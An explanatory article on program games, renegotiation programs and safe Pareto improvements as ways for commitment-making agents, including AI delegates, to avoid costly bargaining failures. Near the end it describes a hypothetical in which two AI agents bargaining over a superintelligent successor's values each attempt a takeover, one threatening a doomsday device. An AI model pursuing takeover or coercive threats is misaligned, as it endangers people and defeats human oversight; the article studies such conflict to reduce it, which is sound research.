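# Renegotiation programs and safe Pareto improvements: when expected-utility maximisers prefer in advance to avoid the worst conflict

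## Why can rational agents who read each other's commitments still end in conflict?

A renegotiation program is a conditional commitment. A party that adopts one bargains as it otherwise would, but if the bargaining ends in conflict and the other side has made the same kind of commitment, both switch to an outcome that is better for each of them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) sets out the theory and argues that, under fairly weak assumptions about what the parties believe, each party prefers to adopt such a program for its own reasons. Such a program is one form of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how all parties play that leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

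War or a failed negotiation destroys something the parties could have shared, so afterwards there is usually a deal that both would have preferred. The theory addresses the old puzzle of why capable parties don't find that deal beforehand. People often answer that the parties cannot trust each other's promises, or that each is hiding something about its strength or aims. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out both explanations by assuming that commitments bind, that each side's commitment can respond to the exact text of the other's, and that everyone knows what every outcome is worth to everyone else. Conflict is still possible because each party has to choose its commitment before it knows what the other has chosen.

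### Efficiency and bargaining problems

Game theorists represent what a player wants by giving each outcome a number, called its payoff or utility. For each option, a player that maximises expected utility multiplies the payoff of every possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds the results. It chooses the option with the largest sum. Such a player prefers an even chance of 3 or 0 to a certain payoff of 1, because the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5.

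DiGiovanni and colleagues use the Scheduling Game as their running example. Two people each ask an AI assistant to arrange a meeting between them. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same one. Player 1 likes slot 1 best, player 2 likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

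| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is efficient if no such change is possible. Meeting in slot 1 is efficient because every other outcome is worse for player 1, and meeting in slot 2 is efficient because every other outcome is worse for player 2. Meeting in slot 3 is inefficient because moving to slot 1 changes the payoffs from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which helps player 1 without hurting player 2. Missing each other gives (0, 0), the worst result in the table for both players.

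The Scheduling Game is a bargaining problem because it has two efficient outcomes and the players rank them differently. (The textbook case is Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.) The typical failure is miscoordination, in which each player does its part of a different efficient outcome. For example, if player 1 names slot 1 and player 2 names slot 2, they don't meet.

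Rational agents who read each other's commitments can still end up in conflict when they disagree about which outcome to reach. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), an essay about how advanced AI systems might come into conflict, DiGiovanni distinguishes this bargaining problem from a collective action problem, in which the parties agree on the outcome they want but lack a safe way to reach it. Commitments that respond to other commitments deal well with collective action problems, but it does not follow that they deal well with bargaining problems.

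### Programs that read programs

A program game is the standard model of such commitments. It starts from a base game, which is the underlying game whose actions and payoffs are at stake; here, that is the Scheduling Game. The players do not choose actions in the base game directly. Each submits a program, which takes the other player's program as its input and returns an action. In symbols, player 1 picks a program $p_1$ from a set $P_1$ and player 2 picks $p_2$ from $P_2$. Their actions are then $p_1(p_2)$ and $p_2(p_1)$, and player $i$ receives

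$$U_i(p_1, p_2) = u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is its payoff in the base game.

The model also requires every program to halt against every program it might meet. Otherwise, two programs that tried to simulate each other could run for ever, and the game would have no outcome. Players must submit their programs simultaneously, so although a program can respond to the other program, a player cannot see the other player's program before choosing their own.

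A "program" in this model can be computer code, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a more informal account of the theory by Macé and colleagues, notes that it could equally be the instructions someone gives to a representative, or the way an AI system chooses to modify itself into a successor. The model requires only a table that lists the pair of actions each pair of programs leads to.

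The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what program games add. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Macé and colleagues set it beside two unconditional programs:

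| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy-matching program** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the other player has submitted the copy-matching program. A player who submits the same text gets 2. Any other text makes the opposing program defect, which leaves the player with at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so a pair of copy-matching programs is stable, and both players cooperate even though the game is played only once and they can't reward or punish each other later. Mutual defection is also stable, but a player loses nothing by switching from "always defect" to the copy-matching program, which does at least as well in every column.

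The same device runs into trouble in the Scheduling Game because the players prefer different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the one obvious agreement to write into the program is that both cooperate. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 would like a program that picks slot 1 when it faces a copy of itself, and player 2 would like one that picks slot 2. The texts of these programs don't match, and the players are left to disagree about which one to copy.

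### Beliefs that may be wrong

Most work on program games looks for Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies such that no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. When the strategies are programs, this is usually called a program equilibrium, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models in games of this kind, defines it that way. But assuming a Nash equilibrium rules out the bargaining failures we want to explain. Suppose player 1 submits "always slot 1" and player 2 submits "always slot 2". If player 2 had known player 1's program, it would have submitted a program that plays slot 1 and received 1 instead of 0, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for miscoordination in general, since by definition the players' strategies belong to different equilibria.

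DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium instead. Each player $i$ has a belief $\beta_i$, a probability distribution over the programs that the other player $j$ might submit. A pair of programs $(p_1^*, p_2^*)$, together with a pair of beliefs $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$, is a subjective equilibrium if for each player

$$p_i^* \in \underset{p_i \in P_i}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_j \sim \beta_i}\, U_i(p_1, p_2).$$

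In words, each player's program maximises that player's expected utility among the available programs, given the player's own beliefs. The formula does not require those beliefs to be true, or the two players' beliefs to be compatible.

The idea comes from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) observed that the usual equilibrium concepts require players to have objective knowledge of the game and of their opponents' strategies, which they often lack. Kalai and Lehrer's own notion was stricter than the one above. *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1991) considered players who meet repeatedly, and required actual play to match what each player's beliefs predict, so that experience can only confirm those beliefs. The 2025 definition has to drop that condition, because when two players each expect a concession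 and then miss the meeting, the outcome contradicts their beliefs.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players in an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will in the long run predict each other accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. Agents who make a single commitment over something very important have no earlier rounds to learn from.

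Subjective equilibrium is a weak concept because an analyst with enough freedom to choose the beliefs can rationalise a great many outcomes. Finding conflict in a subjective equilibrium therefore shows that it can happen between rational players, but is very little evidence of how often it does. The same weakness is an advantage for the positive half of the theory. DiGiovanni and colleagues want to show that players prefer certain programs under any beliefs that meet a few conditions, and such a result covers players who are mistaken about each other as well as players who are right.

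### How both players end with nothing

The paper's miscoordination example needs only two programs per player. The first unconditionally demands the player's preferred slot: "always slot 1" for player 1 and "always slot 2" for player 2. The second concedes to that demand but otherwise plays the player's own preferred slot. Player 2's version plays slot 1 if player 1's code is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 against anything else. Player 1's version is the same with the players and slots swapped.

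It is reasonable to expect an opponent to submit the conceding program, because it gets the best slot from anyone who yields and avoids a clash with anyone who flatly refuses to. To see what player 1 should do if it expects this, let $q$ be the probability it assigns to the conceding program, and suppose for simplicity that "always slot 2" is the only other possibility. Player 1's payoffs are then as follows.

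| Player 1 submits | Against the conceding program | Against "always slot 2" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 1" | 3 | 0 | $3q$ |
| "Always slot 2" | 1 | 1 | $1$ |
| Its own conceding program | 0 | 1 | $1-q$ |

The zero in the bottom row arises when two conceding programs meet. Each gives way only to a flat demand, and neither finds one in the other, so each plays its own slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

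No cleverer program can do better than all three. Player 2's conceding program gives up slot 1 only to the exact text "always slot 1". Against any other text it plays slot 2, so player 1 gets at most 1, the same limit as against "always slot 2". Every program except the flat demand therefore has an expected utility of at most 1. The flat demand has $3q$, so it is the best choice whenever $q$ is above one third.

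The same calculation applies to Player 2. If each player thinks it more than one-third likely that the other will submit the conceding program, both submit flat demands, the assistants name slots 1 and 2, and both players get zero. Neither has miscalculated. With $q$ at 0.4, a player knowingly accepts a 60 per cent chance of no meeting because a 40 per cent chance of 3 has an expected payoff of 1.2, while the safe option gives 1. The choice was optimal *ex ante* (given what the player believed when it chose) but bad *ex post* (given what happened). DiGiovanni's 2023 essay treats confusing these two standards as a main reason people find conflict between very intelligent agents implausible.

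Reading the other side's program did not prevent this, and in one respect it made matters worse. The conceding program can give way to a flat demand only because it can detect one, and the prospect of that concession makes a flat demand worth submitting. Macé and colleagues mention the general worry that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

The example depends on a particular belief about how the other side concedes. Suppose player 2's program yielded to any program about to play slot 1 against it, however that program was written. Player 1's own conceding program would then get 3 against it and still get 1 against "always slot 2", so it would do better than the flat demand. The players end up in conflict because they believe the other side will yield only to someone who cannot yield in turn.

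The players can still miss each other even if each realises that the other is reasoning in the same way. If player 1 becomes sure that player 2 will submit "always slot 2", its best reply is to play slot 2. If player 2 is likewise sure that player 1 will submit "always slot 1", it plays slot 1. Both have then given way, and they miss each other again. They would meet if both expected slot 3, which is natural to expect in such a symmetrical game. But a player that thinks the other will concede with a probability above one third has a reason to pass up slot 3, and most real disputes have no option that stands out so clearly. Macé and colleagues make a similar point about splitting a territory evenly.

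### Why greater intelligence need not help

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that agents' ability to settle on the same answer is largely separate from their intelligence or bargaining skill. He illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to a global nuclear war, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges thinks that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have been enough to guarantee a better course, because several acceptable settlements existed and no principle of individual rationality singles one out.

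Agents who try to agree on a rule for choosing among settlements face another bargaining problem, because a rule that picks the largest total payoff will often favour a different side from one that picks the most equal division. Choosing a method for picking the rule raises the same problem. Torges allows that many advanced agents may be reasonable enough to find principles that all can accept, but he sees no guarantee that AI development will select for this trait.

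DiGiovanni's essay explains why learning may fail to produce agreement. Capable agents can be expected to find the better methods for most problems, but how well a bargaining method works depends on who is on the other side. Two agents that have dealt with different opponents, or began with different expectations, may each arrive at a method that has served it well, and the two methods may clash. Torges points to a human parallel in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In the research he cites, average offers by Western university students mostly lay between 42 and 48 per cent, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. There is some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other than with people from their own, though Torges calls it weak because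 distrust of strangers would produce the same pattern.

A popular proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to refuse unfair ones, more firmly the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone does the same, or if the other side chooses its policy as a best response to yours. A best response is hard to count on, because the other side may refuse to let its demand depend on yours for fear of exploitation, just as you refused to let yours depend on theirs.

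Torges notes that if one party commits first and the other sees it, the second gains nothing from a clash and gives in. But everyone would like to go first, and an agent that waits until it knows the other's demand can no longer influence it. The literature calls the resulting competition a commitment race. Some writers expect agents to escape it by being "updateless", that is, by following the policy they would have wanted to adopt before learning anything that weakens their position. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent thoughtless commitments. But two updateless agents who both ignore each other's demands are playing simultaneous Chicken, and each still has an incentive to hold firm to the extent that it expects the other to swerve.

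DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole. He does not expect extreme demands to be the norm, since a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair one. But he argues that nobody has good grounds to be nearly certain that agents will avoid such conflict, particularly agents whose values are very unlike ours and who may have to make such decisions before they are especially good at bargaining.

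### Why a promise to back down need not help

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the two add up to 120 per cent. Less rigid demands might seem to prevent this conflict, with each system committing to 60 per cent *unless* it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand.

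An agent known to drop its demand when it meets resistance gives the other side a reason to resist, so each agent may conclude that it should keep its demand unconditional. The Scheduling Game has the same structure. The conceding program is a commitment to back down, and "always slot 1" was player 1's best choice because player 1 expected to meet such a program.

Backing down against an opponent that is certain to insist raises a player's payoff from 0 to 1, so a player that expects such an opponent should back down. Macé and colleagues concede that maximally aggressive commitments may be rare among real parties. They add that a party would still not want to switch every time to a proposal compatible with the other's, because the other could then demand any share it liked at no risk. The party wants some protection against the worst result of a clash without giving the other side a reason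 to demand more.

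## What is a safe Pareto improvement?

Suppose two countries would by default go to war over a territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the countries could tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. As a made-up example, suppose the territory is worth 10 to whoever holds it, fighting lowers each side's payoff by 2, and the first country has a 70 per cent chance of winning. War then has an expected payoff of 5 for the first country (7 minus 2) and 1 for the second (3 minus 2), while the lottery gives them 7 and 3. Each side gains 2 by avoiding the fighting, whatever its chance of winning.

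The lottery replaces only the war. If one country would have backed down, it still backs down and nobody draws lots. The countries have to agree on the odds, but they don't have to agree on who deserves the territory or predict whether the other would fight. DiGiovanni mentions a variant in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would and, if that fails, honour the outcome of a simulated war.

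A settlement fixed in advance is harder to agree on than a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a proposal to settle a game of Chicken at random, with an even chance for each driver to be the one who swerves. If each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, both expect to do worse under the proposal. The drivers may also have no firm expectation to compare it with. A driver who does have one has a reason to misreport it, because claiming to have planned to drive straight can help that driver get a better settlement. An SPI avoids these difficulties because it leaves both parties at least as well off whatever they would otherwise have done.

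### Changing the game that delegates play

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; journal version 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The payoffs of this Demand Game are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

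| | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send armies to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. If neither has an army, the dispute ends peacefully even if both demand the desert.

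Each of the two parliaments appoints a delegate, whose judgement it trusts more than its own, to make the decision. By default, it tells the delegate to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They therefore can't work out what the default is worth to them, or look for a fixed deal that is worth more.

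What they can do is change the game that the delegates play. Write $\Gamma$ for the original game, $\Gamma^s$ for the changed one, and $\Pi(\cdot)$ for the outcome that the delegates reach in a given game. The changed game is an SPI on the original if, for every player $i$,

$$u_i\big(\Pi(\Gamma^s)\big) \ge u_i\big(\Pi(\Gamma)\big) \quad \text{with certainty,}$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff of the parliament, which may differ from the payoff that the delegate is told to pursue.

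In the Demand Game, the parliaments forbid both delegates to raise an army. They also tell them to treat a clash of two unarmed demands, which is really worth 1 to each country, as if it were worth −3. The delegates then face this game:

| | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

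This is certain to be an improvement if two assumptions about the delegates hold. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play. Going without an army is strictly dominated in the original game, so the delegates will play as if only the four cells in the top left corner existed.

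Oesterheld and Conitzer's other assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in corresponding ways once they have deleted the dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and rescale each player's payoffs, multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. The changed game has the same payoffs as the top left corner of the original, with "no army" in place of "army". So the delegates will both demand the desert in the changed game exactly when they would have gone to war in the original, and each country then really gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases both countries get what they would have got in the original game.

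The army game has one equilibrium that treats the two countries alike. In it, each country demands the desert with probability one quarter, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 1 in the changed game. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this equilibrium but don't rely on it, because most games are not symmetrical and many have no equilibrium that everyone would expect.

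The two assumptions are compatible. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate has a book with one page for every structurally distinct game and a recommended action on each page. The delegate deletes the dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains and follows the recommendation. But the assumptions can fail for real delegates. A dominated action can become worth taking if the delegates will meet again or can make commitments of their own. Delegates may also respond to the names of actions or the history of a dispute, so they may play two games with the same payoffs differently.

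Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed its delegate unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instructing the delegate to play the changed game if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. A country that departs from this pair then faces an armed demand and gets at most 0, which is also the least it can get by complying. The two instructions therefore form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the same for every SPI, provided that the default gives each player at least the payoff that its opponents can't stop it from getting.

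### Improvements without delegates

The false payoff in the Demand Game works only if each side believes that the other's delegate really will treat a harmless clash as a disaster, since a delegate who knew it was harmless could demand the desert more freely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that making this credible takes a good deal of insight into how the delegate thinks, which seems unattainable when the interested parties make the decision in their own heads. Their alternative uses commitments that others can check afterwards from what the players did, so a court or a concern for reputation could enforce them.

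The alternative is a token game. The players first promise to act in the real game in a way that depends on the token game's result. They then write down moves that have no effect in themselves and reveal them at the same time. The promise gives these moves real payoffs. If the token game is isomorphic to the original game and better for everyone in each outcome, it is an SPI.

The main example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim either the disputed part of the seaway or the whole, and can back its claim with a navy or an announcement. Claiming the whole is strictly dominated, so by default we can ignore it. Each cell in the table below shows the original payoffs, then the token payoffs.

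| | Country 2: announcement | Country 2: navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: announcement** | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| **Country 1: navy** | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

If each country expects to get about 5 by default, no fixed agreement can satisfy both, because the largest total payoff anywhere in the game is 7. The token game still improves on the default for both. An original payoff of $v$ becomes $0.6v + 2$, which is higher than $v$ for every payoff below 5. The countries reach the new payoffs by using the dominated actions. For example, if one country sends its navy to claim the whole seaway while the other announces a claim to all of it, their payoffs are 8 and −1. Doing this two-thirds of the time and the reverse one-third of the time gives them 5 and 2. (The 2025 text prints −5.5 for the clash of navies, but its own formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve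 by tossing a coin between joint control and war.)

A clash in the token game still leads to war half the time. The clash has to stay bad because the players now bargain for themselves with their real payoffs, and they would bargain differently if a clash were harmless.

This is a severe restriction, because the conversion from old payoffs to new ones has to follow a straight line for each player, and a straight-line conversion that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged. In the army version of the Demand Game, the outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both efficient, so an improvement can't alter either. Each country's payoffs of 2 and 0 therefore stay the same, and so does the −3 for war. A simple token game can't help Aliceland and Bobbesia, or the two people in the Scheduling Game, which also has two efficient outcomes.

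In their newer paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld loosen the restriction by letting players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the token result. The contract alone would give an SPI in the Demand Game if payoffs behave like money. Whenever both token moves are demands, the countries keep the peace, which is worth 1 to each, and each pays the outsider 4. This leaves each with −3, the same as after a war, so their reasons for demanding or refraining don't change. An outsider who puts the chance of a clash at one in sixteen would pay up to 0.5 for the contract. If the countries split that sum, each is better off by 0.25 in every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements of this kind exist in nearly every game whose total payoff varies between outcomes. In their experiments on randomly generated games, the extensions, especially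 payments between players, made SPIs more frequent and larger.

If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they need neither an outsider nor a straight line. They can agree to carry out the default if it is efficient and something better otherwise. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI then exists whenever an inefficient outcome survives the deletion of dominated actions. They note that this is close to the commitments that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, where each side can see the other's default by reading the other's program.

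### The general definition

These models have a common form. The players start with some profile of strategies $\mathbf{p} = (p_1, p_2)$, and a transformation $\mathbf{f}$ replaces it with another. The transformation is an SPI on a set of profiles $\mathcal{P}$ if

$$U_i\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})\big) \ge U_i(\mathbf{p}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \mathbf{p} \in \mathcal{P}.$$

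DiGiovanni and colleagues add that at least one player must do strictly better under at least one profile, which rules out the transformation that changes nothing. They also write $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})$ as $(f_1(p_1), f_2(p_2))$, so each player's new program depends only on that player's old program. A player can therefore make its half of the change without knowing what the other was going to do.

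The models differ in which original profiles they allow and in what they change. The table below follows DiGiovanni's comparison of them.

| Model | What the original profile can be | What the transformation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | The true game, with any way of playing games that meets the two assumptions | The game that the delegates receive |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld, token games | The same | The players play a token game and a rule turns its result into real actions |
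| DiGiovanni and colleagues | Any pair of programs | A version of each program that can renegotiate replaces the original |

In the Scheduling Game, one such transformation moves every missed meeting to slot 3. Whatever programs the players intended to use, each player now gets 1 instead of 0 when they would have missed each other, and all other outcomes stay the same.

The safety requirement excludes some agreements that both parties would be glad to sign. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the default could lead to payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4), while the players also have a joint option worth 3 to each. If these are the only possible default outcomes and are equally likely, each player expects 2 and would gain on average by taking the 3. But the agreement is not an SPI, because the player who would have got 4 ends up with less. Both default outcomes are efficient, and no SPI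 can improve on either. SPIs are most useful to players who don't know the odds or disagree about them, since other players may do better with an ordinary deal.

### The selection problem

A game may have many SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to use, so choosing an SPI can itself be a bargaining problem. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 wants to replace every missed meeting with a meeting in slot 1, worth (3, 1), and player 2 wants to replace it with a meeting in slot 2, worth (1, 3). Each proposal is an SPI, since both players prefer either meeting to none. If each player insists on its own proposal and they fall back on their original programs when the proposals differ, they still miss the meeting.

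Oesterheld and Conitzer raised this difficulty themselves. They imagine an extra unarmed option in the Demand Game that gives Aliceland the desert peacefully if the two countries clash. Aliceland would prefer an SPI built on that option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. A player may also not know which SPI is better for it. If one SPI mainly improves on war and another on the peaceful outcomes, the choice between them depends on how likely war was, and the parliaments turned to SPIs because they couldn't estimate that likelihood.

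They reply that a player can benefit without solving the problem by instructing its delegate to accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on that SPI is possible. In a game like the Demand Game, every such SPI removes the war, so even the more compliant side gains a lot. A symmetrical game may also have one symmetrical SPI that both sides would naturally pick.

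This is good advice for a player who mainly fears the conflict. It doesn't guarantee agreement, because a player who expects the other to concede has a reason to insist on its own favourite. "Always slot 1" was the best choice for a player with that expectation. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome.

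### The justification gap

Oesterheld has pointed out another weakness, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI in the delegation model makes both parliaments better off than if they had told their delegates to play the true game. But as DiGiovanni restates the problem, nothing guarantees that the delegates do better for their parliaments in the changed game than in every other game the parliaments could have given them.

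For instance, Aliceland might order its delegate to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia's delegate sees the order and gives way, Aliceland gets 2, whereas the SPI might have given it 1 or 0. The proof that the SPI is better than the default has no bearing on this comparison. It doesn't help much that the SPI is a program equilibrium, because the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what its opponents can't prevent it from getting. In the Demand Game that minimum is 0, so there is also an equilibrium in which Aliceland takes the desert and Bobbesia yields.

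DiGiovanni suggests that one way to close the gap is to find a transformation that is an SPI on every possible set of original programs, as he and his colleagues aimed to do in the program game. No default then has a special status. If Aliceland is tempted by a flat demand, the transformation covers that program too, so Aliceland can submit a version that makes the same demand but can renegotiate. When Bobbesia's program has also been transformed, this version does at least as well for Aliceland as the flat demand would have done against Bobbesia's original program.

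But the definition compares what happens when both players transform their programs with what happens when neither does. A player that chooses its program alone can transform only its own. It has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile given its beliefs about the other player, who may refuse to renegotiate or may demand more from a player who is willing to renegotiate.

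## How does a renegotiation program work, and why would an expected-utility maximiser adopt one?

A renegotiation program contains a default program, the one the player would otherwise have submitted. It plays this default unless the other player's program also renegotiates and both propose the same improvement on the outcome their defaults would have produced.

Renegotiation programs exchange no messages. Each has the full text of the other, so each can compute on its own what the two defaults would do and whether the two proposals match. Both do the same calculation on the same texts, so they reach the same answer.

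### The algorithm

The proposals come from a renegotiation function, written $\mathbf{rn}$. It takes an outcome of the base game, that is, a pair of actions $\mathbf{a}$, and returns an outcome that is at least as good for everyone:

$$u_i\big(\mathbf{rn}(\mathbf{a})\big) \ge u_i(\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every outcome } \mathbf{a}.$$

DiGiovanni and colleagues also require that at least one player does strictly better for at least one outcome. An efficient outcome can't be improved for one player without making another worse off, so a renegotiation function can change payoffs only where the outcome is inefficient. In the Scheduling Game, one such function replaces every missed meeting with a meeting in slot 3 and leaves every other outcome unchanged.

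Player $i$'s renegotiation program combines a function $\mathbf{rn}^i$ with a default program $p_i^{\text{def}}$. Given the other player's program $p_j$, it runs the following lines, numbered as in the published algorithm.

| Line | What player $i$'s program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether $p_j$ is also a renegotiation program, with some function $\mathbf{rn}^j$ and some default $p_j^{\text{def}}$ |
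| 2 | If so, works out the default outcome $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, in which player $i$ plays $p_i^{\text{def}}(p_j^{\text{def}})$ and player $j$ plays $p_j^{\text{def}}(p_i^{\text{def}})$ |
| 3 | Checks whether $\mathbf{rn}^i(\hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \mathbf{rn}^j(\hat{\mathbf{a}})$ |
| 4 | If the two proposals are equal, plays player $i$'s part of the proposed outcome |
| 5–6 | If they differ, plays player $i$'s part of $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ |
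| 7–8 | If $p_j$ is not a renegotiation program, plays $p_i^{\text{def}}(p_j)$ |

Line 1 checks how the other program is written. Work on program games usually assumes that players can verify whether a program follows a given template, so the renegotiation program can classify the other one without running it. Line 2 then runs only the two defaults, which avoids the endless mutual simulation that program games have to rule out.

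The test in line 3 requires the two proposals to be exactly the same outcome. It isn't enough that both players would gain from either. But the functions need to return the same proposal only for the outcome that the defaults produce.

Lines 6 and 8 both fall back on the default program, but in line 6 it takes the other player's default as input, and in line 8 it takes the other player's whole program. A default that reacts to the presence of renegotiation code could therefore behave differently in the two lines.

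### Two examples

Suppose the players of the Scheduling Game were about to submit the flat demands "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", which lead to payoffs of (0, 0). Instead, each submits a renegotiation program with their flat demand as the default and the function that moves missed meetings to slot 3. In line 1, each program recognises the other. In line 2, both compute that the defaults would choose slots 1 and 2. Both functions change this to a meeting in slot 3, so the proposals match in line 3 and both programs play slot 3 in line 4. Each player gets 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the players might settle on this function because it is fair enough for both to accept.

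If player 2 had submitted the plain program "always slot 2", player 1's renegotiation program would have gone from line 1 to line 8 and played slot 1. The players would have missed each other, as they would have without any renegotiation code.

DiGiovanni gives an example with higher stakes in his 2026 research agenda. Agents A and B are negotiating what values to give a superintelligent successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A is inclined to demand a 50 per cent share of the successor's values whatever happens. B is inclined to demand 80 per cent and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B triggers the device.

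In the renegotiating versions, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. But each program also proposes that, if the demands clash and the other program renegotiates too, both agents attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the agents fight for control and neither triggers a device. The fight is still inefficient, but the algorithm requires only that neither agent does worse than it would have done by default.

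B keeps its threat against counterparts that don't renegotiate, and its program still triggers the device when one of them refuses. Both agents also keep their original demands, with A asking for 50 per cent and B for 80 whether or not the other side renegotiates. DiGiovanni points out that the agents' willingness to use these programs depends on conditions like these, and he leaves the others aside in the example.

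### Why a pair of renegotiation programs is an SPI

DiGiovanni and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that any renegotiation function gives rise to a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Given a renegotiation function $\mathbf{rn}$, for each player $i$, let $f_i$ turn any original program $p_i$ into the renegotiation program with default $p_i$ and renegotiation function $\mathbf{rn}$. Then the transformation $\mathbf{f} = (f_1, f_2)$ is an SPI.

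This follows from reading the algorithm with both programs transformed. Each recognises the other in line 1. The default outcome in line 2 is $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p})$, the pair of actions that the original programs would have played. The players use the same function, so their proposals are equal in line 3, and in line 4 they play the improved outcome. For each player $i$,

$$U_i\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})\big) = u_i\big(\mathbf{rn}(\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p}))\big) \ge u_i\big(\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p})\big) = U_i(\mathbf{p}).$$

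To be an SPI, $\mathbf{rn}$ must also strictly improve the outcome of at least one pair of original programs, as it does for the two flat demands in the Scheduling Game.

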